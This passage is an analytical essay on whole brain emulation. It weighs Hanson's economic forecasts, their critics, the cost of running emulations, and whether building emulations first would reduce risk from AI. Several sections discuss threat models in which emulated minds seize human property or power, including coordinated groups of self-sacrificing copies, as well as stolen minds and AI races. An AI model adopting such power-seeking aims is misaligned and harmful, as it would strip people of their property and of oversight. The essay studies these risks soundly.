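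His other argument comes from history. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits two million years of world production with three periods of steady exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom quotes the doubling times as 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years, so growth sped up about 246-fold with farming and 144-fold with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to between 9 and 16 days. If the economy's actual doubling time of fifteen years is used instead, the result is 22 to 38 days, which is close to Hanson's estimate of a month.

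Two jumps are very little evidence for a pattern, and the 1998 paper calls the inference weak. The pattern also does not show what would cause the next jump, so it supports fast growth from other kinds of AI just as much as from emulations.

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics at George Mason, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" in a review for Econlib (2016). He expected zoning laws, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to prevent it, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the same reasoning would have ruled out the farming and industrial revolutions, which obstacles delayed but didn't stop. He added that a city that removed the obstacles to an emulation economy might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered in a second Econlib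 post that faster growth runs into more obstacles, and called odds of one in a million generous.

Caplan is right that Hanson's factory figures leave out a lot. Mines, power stations and building sites would also have to double every month, and the slowest essential input would limit growth. But Caplan's estimate of one in a million is far too confident, given that growth has already sped up more than a hundredfold twice. The wage argument would hold even if growth were much slower, since it only requires the supply of copies to grow faster than the demand for them.

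### What happens to biological humans

Biological humans could not compete for wages, but at the start they would own nearly everything. Hanson expects them to live like wealthy retirees, with a shrinking share of the world's wealth but rapidly growing wealth overall. Investments that kept pace with an economy doubling every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

People with nothing invested would get none of this. Hanson advises readers to diversify their assets away from wages, but many people have few assets besides their ability to work. The 1994 essay suggests that if voters demanded action, governments should tax emulations and copying instead of banning them, and give the money to whoever would otherwise lose out. Without such a transfer, a society could become enormously rich while many of the humans in it had no income.

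Even rich humans would depend on emulations continuing to respect their property. Hanson thinks this is a reasonable hope, because emulations would rely on the same courts and banks and would also retire one day. Caplan objected that emulations would live through millennia of history in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk would be about 40% per human year.

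That figure implies about a hundred generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed and 30 years per generation, there would be about 33, which lowers the risk to 15%. The 0.5% is Caplan's own illustration, but he is right that institutions would have to stay stable for a very long time, as the emulations experience it, to protect people for even a few years. Hanson replied that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would come after the age of em, which might last a year or two.

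### Obedient workers and altered minds

Caplan also argued that employers would copy the most obedient people and keep them as slaves. He wrote that fear can motivate workers who cannot quit, even in complex jobs, and cited Stalin's nuclear scientists. Hanson replied that pain is a poor motivator for creative work. He also thinks slavery would add little profit, since free emulations would already work for little more than their running costs. An owner could still profit, though, if fear did make slaves work better. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would be either murder victims or volunteers who expected decent treatment.

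At Hanson's request, Caplan checked five random pages of the book and judged 80% of their content wrong. Hanson counted only 63% marked wrong in Caplan's own notes, and attributed half of that to Caplan's view that emulations would be like robots, without human personalities. The check is therefore better evidence of how much the book depends on emulations staying recognisably human than of how accurate it is.

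Alexander thinks emulated minds would not stay human for long. Stimulants already help people concentrate, and an employer could produce a similar effect in selected parts of an emulated brain, then restore a backup if anything went wrong. Worse, an employer might control the circuits that produce pleasure. He fears this would lead to workers who never think, or want to think, about anything except their task. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that rest, wandering thoughts and friendships help people do good work, so competition would tend to preserve them.

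Hanson's reply is fairly convincing for the first emulations, but less so for later ones. Researchers could keep altering copies by trial and error, without a theory of how the brain works. The assumption that brains are too opaque to redesign would probably weaken over the course of the era, which the emulations would experience as very long.

### Hanson's forecast for AI

In a 2008 Overcoming Bias post about Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, Hanson called emulation the most likely route to artificial intelligence. His main reason was the slow progress of ordinary AI. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked researchers with at least 20 years in the field how much of the distance to human-level ability they had seen covered in that time. They usually answered 5 to 10%, which at a constant pace implies 200 to 400 years to cover the whole distance. He thought emulations would arrive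 within roughly a century, when other AI would be less than halfway to human level.

Alexander pointed out that Hanson had relied on informal conversations about AI, although AI researchers had given much earlier dates in published surveys, and that he had not asked neuroscientists the same question about emulation. Alexander also expected more money and better tools to speed up AI. Hanson replied that he claimed less expertise on how likely his scenario was than on what would happen in it. In the book, he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of cases if its assumptions held and in at least 10% overall, which suggests he gave the assumptions about a one-in-three chance of holding.

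In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson stood by the forecast and dismissed recent AI demonstrations as no more impressive for their time than earlier ones. He also argued that emulations would not immediately bring about other human-level AI. Three centuries of AI progress at the old pace would span about twenty doublings of the economy. If emulations arrived halfway through, the remaining ten doublings might take only ten months, but fast emulations would experience those months as at least ten centuries.

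The forecast now looks wrong, since today's AI systems are surely more than halfway to human ability and human emulation is still far off. The researchers Hanson sampled may have described the previous twenty years accurately, but progress in those years was a poor guide to progress with later methods.

### The price of an emulated hour

Hanson's wage argument also depends on emulations being cheap. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, estimates what one would cost to run on current hardware. The memo starts from the 2025 report's model with five compartments per neuron. If synapses are updated only when spikes arrive, memory determines the number of chips needed, which the memo estimates at about 20,000 equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor. At $2 per chip per hour, the emulation would cost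 $40,000 an hour, within a full range of $20,000 to $80,000. A senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour.

The same chips could run the emulation at up to about five times human speed. The model updates every neuron once per tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. Each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, each step can last 20 microseconds, but at ten times it can last only 10, which is less than the update takes. At Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times, a step would last a tenth of a microsecond, much less time than it takes to send a message between chips.

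At five times human speed, an hour of emulated thought would cost $8,000. To match a worker paid $200 an hour, costs would have to fall 40-fold at that speed, or 200-fold at ordinary human speed. Hanson's result requires a larger fall, because he expects wages to settle at up to four times the hardware cost. In his model, wages are certain to be below $200 an hour only if an hour of emulated thought costs less than $50, which requires a 160-fold fall at the faster speed or an 800-fold fall at ordinary speed. For a worker paid $20 an hour, all of these factors are ten times larger.

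Ordinary progress in computing could close much of this gap. If costs halved every two years, they would fall 200-fold in about fifteen years. Even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. If neuron modelling matured last, the hardware might already be cheap by then, and wages could collapse with little warning.

Several of the memo's assumptions could also be wrong. Many of its figures are rough estimates that djbinder made with help from the AI model Claude. The figure of 20,000 chips assumes that many of the weakest synapses can be deleted, which nobody has shown to be safe in a realistic brain model. Without that deletion, the number is closer to 40,000. The arithmetic alone would need only about 5,000 chips, so much of the rented processing power would go unused. Hanson assumes specialised hardware, and chips with more memory and less processing power could be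 considerably cheaper. The level of detail in the brain model matters even more. For an illustration in the 1994 essay, Hanson assumed a model that needed about 600 times less computing and 16 times less memory than the memo's. But if emulations need molecular detail, the memo's price is far too low.

Cheaper chips would not help emulations compete with other AI, because they would make that AI cheaper too. By the memo's estimate, 20,000 H100s could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model instead of one emulation. Hanson's wage argument applies to any worker that can be copied, so competition would push the price of AI labour down towards the cost of its hardware. For jobs that AI could do, that price would be far below the cost of running an emulation, so employers would pay for emulations only when they specifically wanted a human mind.

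## Would it be safer if emulations came first?

Safety is one reason to want a human mind, even if it costs much more. Nobody knows how to reliably give a superintelligent AI values that people could live with, and an emulated person might have such values from the start. Some researchers have therefore proposed funding brain emulation so that it arrives before other kinds of human-level AI. This would be differential technological development, the policy of speeding up technologies that reduce a risk relative to those that create it. Bostrom considered the proposal in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* and was mostly unpersuaded.

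### Human motives

Programmers who wanted an AI to promote fairness or happiness would have to specify those things in terms a machine could use. Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, calls this a Herculean task and thinks a safe emulation would be much easier. An emulation of a kind person would need no definition of kindness. Eth also expects minor mistakes to do little harm because brains are resilient. He notes that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies.

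People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which supports Eth's point about resilience. But djbinder's memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, gives reasons to think that learning and personality are more fragile. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair memory, and changing one amino acid in an enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore be coherent but drift from the original, as a person might after years on a drug. It could pass a psychiatric interview on its first day and have different values a few months later.

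Developers might not even aim for an exact copy. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, notes that preserving someone's values might take higher fidelity than producing a useful worker, so a company could stop before the values were preserved. It could also use machine learning to fill gaps in its knowledge of neurons. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that this would erode the human values that made emulation attractive. It is much easier to train a system to be useful than to be human, so the result might behave like the original person for 30 seconds and then gradually turn into something else.

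Even a perfect copy would be only as trustworthy as the person copied, and Bostrom doubted that anyone could predict how a person would behave with superhuman abilities and a chance to rule the world. Eth hopes that society would choose unusually ethical people to scan, especially while the technology was new and the public was debating it. But he concedes that in an economy like the one Hanson describes, the market would select for profitable workers instead. The first volunteers would have to accept a procedure that destroys their brains, so they would probably be unusually tolerant of risk, a worrying trait in someone about to become very powerful.

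An emulation's human motives would still provide some safety. Very few humans want everyone dead, whereas an AI with arbitrary goals might have no reason to keep people alive, so emulation probably protects better against extinction than against tyranny.

### Predictability and takeoff

People have long experience with the abilities and limits of human minds, but none with those of a new kind of AI. Bostrom accepted this as a point in favour of emulations, but only unmodified ones. Nobody knows how a human mind would respond to changes meant to make it smarter, and careful engineers might design an AI to be understandable both before and after such changes.

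In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon suggested getting predictability from testing instead. Developers could repeatedly start the same emulated person from the same saved state, see how they behaved in many situations, and then give them a narrow role. This would work best for short tasks. An emulation that has passed a thousand one-hour tests may still change over a year of work, and restarting it every hour would prevent it from doing long research projects.

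Emulation might also slow takeoff, the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Eth argues that the brain's messy architecture would be hard to improve quickly, and that one more human-level mind could not seize power in a world that already had seven billion. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also think, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at first.

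Bostrom saw no clear reason to expect a slower takeoff, although he allowed that emulations might use computers less efficiently and so have less spare hardware to expand into. But if neuroscience is the last technology to mature, as now looks likely, there may be plenty of spare hardware. Wanting emulations soon also conflicts with wanting time to prepare. Bostrom thought superintelligence would generally be safer if it arrived later, because researchers would have longer to work out how to control it.

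### Four thousand years of safety research

Salamon's most striking argument is that a lead in emulation could give emulated researchers thousands of years to work out how to build AI safely. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before anyone else. With the same lead in emulation, a country that ran its emulations at 1,000 times human speed would give them four thousand years of subjective time. Bostrom gave a similar example, in which a six-month lead at 100,000 times human speed becomes fifty thousand years. In either case, the country or project in the lead could also copy its best researchers and divide the problem among them.

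On current hardware, the lead would be much less useful. The memo puts the limit at about five times human speed, so a four-year lead would give emulations twenty years of subjective time, and a six-month lead would give them two and a half. There would also be few copies. The memo uses a forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027, and 1% of those would run about 50 emulations.

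A lot of current safety research consists of experiments on trained models, which faster thinking would not speed up, though faster chips would help. If training a model takes a month, a researcher running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the wait as 83 years. Bostrom expected controlling AI to depend more on insight than on trial and error. If he was right, the extra thinking time would be very valuable, but so far the field has moved toward trial and error.

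Emulations could help in less dramatic ways. Eth suggests that they could give an AI in training far more human feedback than biological people could. Salamon points out that emulations would speed up along with their computers, so the AI programs they supervised would not seem to them to get faster and faster. Bostrom agrees that a smaller gap between supervisors and AI would make control easier, though he thinks the gap might still be wide.

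### Theft, races and coups

The history of the atomic bomb also shows the risk of relying on a lead. Soviet spies obtained much of the American design, which helped shorten the American lead to four years. An emulation would be a file, so a thief would get the working mind along with the method for making it. The thief could put a stolen scientist to work, or question copies until one gave up its secrets. Rivals who expected a four-year lead to become four thousand years would have a strong motive to steal one, and Bostrom feared that the losing side might even attack.

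For these reasons, Eckersley and Sandberg think that much of the danger depends on computer security. If owners can keep control of their processors, emulation appears comparatively safe, and publishing the methods would make it safer still. If processors are easy to steal, emulation could destabilise relations between countries, and openness might make this worse. They tentatively favour open research and open-source software because they see some arguments that computers can be made secure. This recommendation relies too heavily on future security, given how often attackers break into well-defended networks today. Developers who wait can still publish a method if security improves, whereas they cannot withdraw one they have already published.

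Emulations could also seize power themselves. Salamon worried that copies of one person might take over through business or hacking. Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes pressures that would favour groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Human conspiracies often fail because someone backs out or talks, which would happen much less often in such a group. This weakens Eth's comparison with seven billion humans, who have never been able to cooperate so closely.

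The emulations themselves could suffer. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that acceptable AI development must avoid both building dangerous systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. These aims conflict badly for emulations, because restarting someone whenever their opinions change would make them more predictable but would be a terrible way to treat a person. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* warns that, without preparation, society might treat a human emulation as a nonentity. The philosopher Robert Long, at the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, considered emulations an easy case for moral concern because they would be so similar to humans. Mistreatment would also undermine the safety argument. Emulations are supposed to be safe because they care about people, and abuse would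 give them reasons to stop caring.

### A second transition

Even if emulations came first and the transition to them went well, someone could still build synthetic AI. Bostrom expected mature AI to be more powerful than emulations, because the brain's structure would not limit its designers. Developing emulations first therefore involves two dangerous transitions, instead of the single one involved in going straight to AI. If the first transition ends in catastrophe with probability p₁, and the second with probability p₂ given that the world survived the first, the total risk is p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂.

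Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to synthetic AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Developing emulations first carries a 5% risk but lowers the later risk from AI to 12%. The total risk of the emulations-first route is then 5% + 95% × 12%, or 16.4%, which is 3.6 percentage points lower than the direct route. If emulations reduced the later risk only to 16%, this advantage would disappear.

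Bostrom concluded that pursuing emulations first was attractive only to people who were quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI. The invented numbers illustrate why. If emulations still carried a 5% risk and cut the later risk by two-fifths, they would reduce a 60% risk from the direct route to a total of about 39%, but increase a 5% risk to almost 8%.

Eth accepts that a second transition would follow and considers it more dangerous than the arrival of emulations. He still wants emulations first, because if a team of fast, highly capable emulations could not build safe AI, ordinary humans would be even less likely to manage it. This is a good argument if the emulations have time to work carefully. But Eth also notes that firms in Hanson's very competitive economy might neglect safeguards, and Bostrom thought that emulations could start a new race to build AI.

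### What a push for emulation might produce

A programme to develop emulation might produce brain-like AI instead. Salamon was least sure about this part of her case, because better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would speed up both technologies. Bostrom called this link a technology coupling, a term he got from Shulman. His main worry was that the programme would end in neuromorphic AI, which he expected to be the least safe kind of AI. Its builders could copy useful pieces of the brain without understanding how the whole worked, and the result would lack human motives unless someone added them.

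Suppose, again with invented numbers, that neuromorphic AI carries a 30% risk. If a push for emulation produces neuromorphic AI with probability q and emulations otherwise, the total risk is 30% × q + 16.4% × (1 − q). This exceeds the 20% risk of the direct route once q is above about 26%. Synthetic AI might also arrive first despite the push. That possibility makes the push matter less, but emulations would still have to be nearly three times as likely as neuromorphic AI for the push to reduce risk.

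Bostrom's ranking depends on synthetic AI being easier to understand, an assumption that has held up poorly. Developers train today's leading models rather than design their inner workings, and they cannot fully explain how the models work. If neuromorphic AI were only slightly riskier than synthetic AI as a result, at 22%, pushing for emulation would remain worthwhile until the chance of getting neuromorphic AI reached about 64%.

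Eth agrees that neuromorphic AI would be the worst outcome, and he supports a push for emulation only if it would not make that outcome more likely. He proposes funding nanoscale neural probes, which do not exist yet but would record activity inside large numbers of living neurons. He thinks emulation needs them because so much of the brain's computing happens within cells and synapses, and a scan of a dead brain cannot show this activity. Neuromorphic AI needs only general principles, so its builders could probably do without the probes.

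Eth admits that probes would also speed up neuromorphic AI relative to synthetic AI. But he expects neuromorphic AI and emulation to arrive close together, with synthetic AI further away from both, so a gain of a few years could easily put emulation ahead of neuromorphic AI but would rarely change whether either beat synthetic AI. That was reasonable in 2017, but synthetic AI is now so far ahead that probes would probably not put either of the others first. Probes that showed how living circuits compute would also be very useful to anyone trying to apply the brain's principles to AI.

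Bostrom suggested funding scanning instead of neuron modelling, because scanning was less likely to spill over into AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a programme that went all the way to emulation could not avoid spillover this way, because anyone who could copy a whole brain would first be able to copy parts of one, and AI companies would use those parts. The post estimates that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems would do harm, and that only complete success would do good. It mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million that hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

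*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows that mapping the brain's wiring might be an exception, and a commenter who agreed with most of the post was enthusiastic about some mapping projects. Wiring maps seem relatively safe to fund. But an emulation that learns also needs the rules by which synapses change, and those rules are probably what AI companies would most like to know.

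### Too late without a moratorium

Bostrom observed that a push for emulation could change which technology came first only if emulation and AI were close and AI was slightly ahead, but they are no longer close. Djbinder expects human-level AI to arrive first and to help finish the work on emulation, but thinks finishing would still take at least six months and more likely over a year. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature, preparing brain tissue takes weeks, and researchers would want to emulate a mouse before they destroyed a human brain. Other AI would keep improving in the meantime. Djbinder concludes that emulations could affect the outcome only if a global moratorium stopped AI development until they were ready.

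The memo then works out how much earlier funding would help in that case. Suppose the moratorium has a constant monthly chance h of collapsing, and emulations take T months to build with the funding and T + Δ months without it. The funding matters only if the moratorium lasts for T months and then collapses within the next Δ months. The probability of this is

e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hΔ)), which is at most hΔ × e^(−hT).

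If h is very small, the moratorium will probably outlast the delay, so saving Δ months gains little. If h is very large, the moratorium will probably collapse before emulations are ready, whether or not those months are saved. The upper limit is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT) (e ≈ 2.72).

The memo estimates that spending $100 million before human-level AI arrives would save about 0.3 months, and it sets T at 12. The gain is then at most 0.3/(2.72 × 12), or about 0.9%. Djbinder uses 0.3% instead, because h is unlikely to have exactly the most favourable value. The memo also gives a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and the world would agree to a moratorium, and assumes that having emulations in time would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these three figures gives a reduction in overall risk of about three in a million for the $100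 million.

The 0.3 months is the figure most worth disputing. It is small because djbinder expects advanced AI to redo most of the earlier research faster and better. If a much larger programme could save a whole year, cutting 24 months to 12, the gain could be as high as 25%.

Some researchers think that kind of acceleration is possible. The Foresight workshop brought thirty of them together near Oxford in May 2023 to discuss whether faster work on emulation could reduce the danger from AI. Its report lists three conditions for this: human-level AI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and that effort must not create other serious risks. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, told the workshop that uploading a human might be possible within five years, and that scanning the brain would take a year and cost less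 than $100 million. His cost estimate looks far too low, since the microscopes alone would probably cost billions.

Supporters of a push for emulation also argue that a world with emulations would have less need for other AI and would already police its computers closely. Emulations would reduce the need for other AI only if they were cheap enough to compete with it, which they would not be on current hardware. Faster economic growth could also increase spending on AI research even if AI's share of the economy fell.

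The workshop's first condition is the hardest to meet now, because AI has advanced so much since 2023. A billion-dollar effort would be hard to justify on safety grounds without a moratorium already in sight. Small projects are easier to defend. By the memo's estimates, spending $10 million would reduce risk about five times as much per dollar as spending $100 million, and spending it on wiring maps would probably give AI developers relatively little help.
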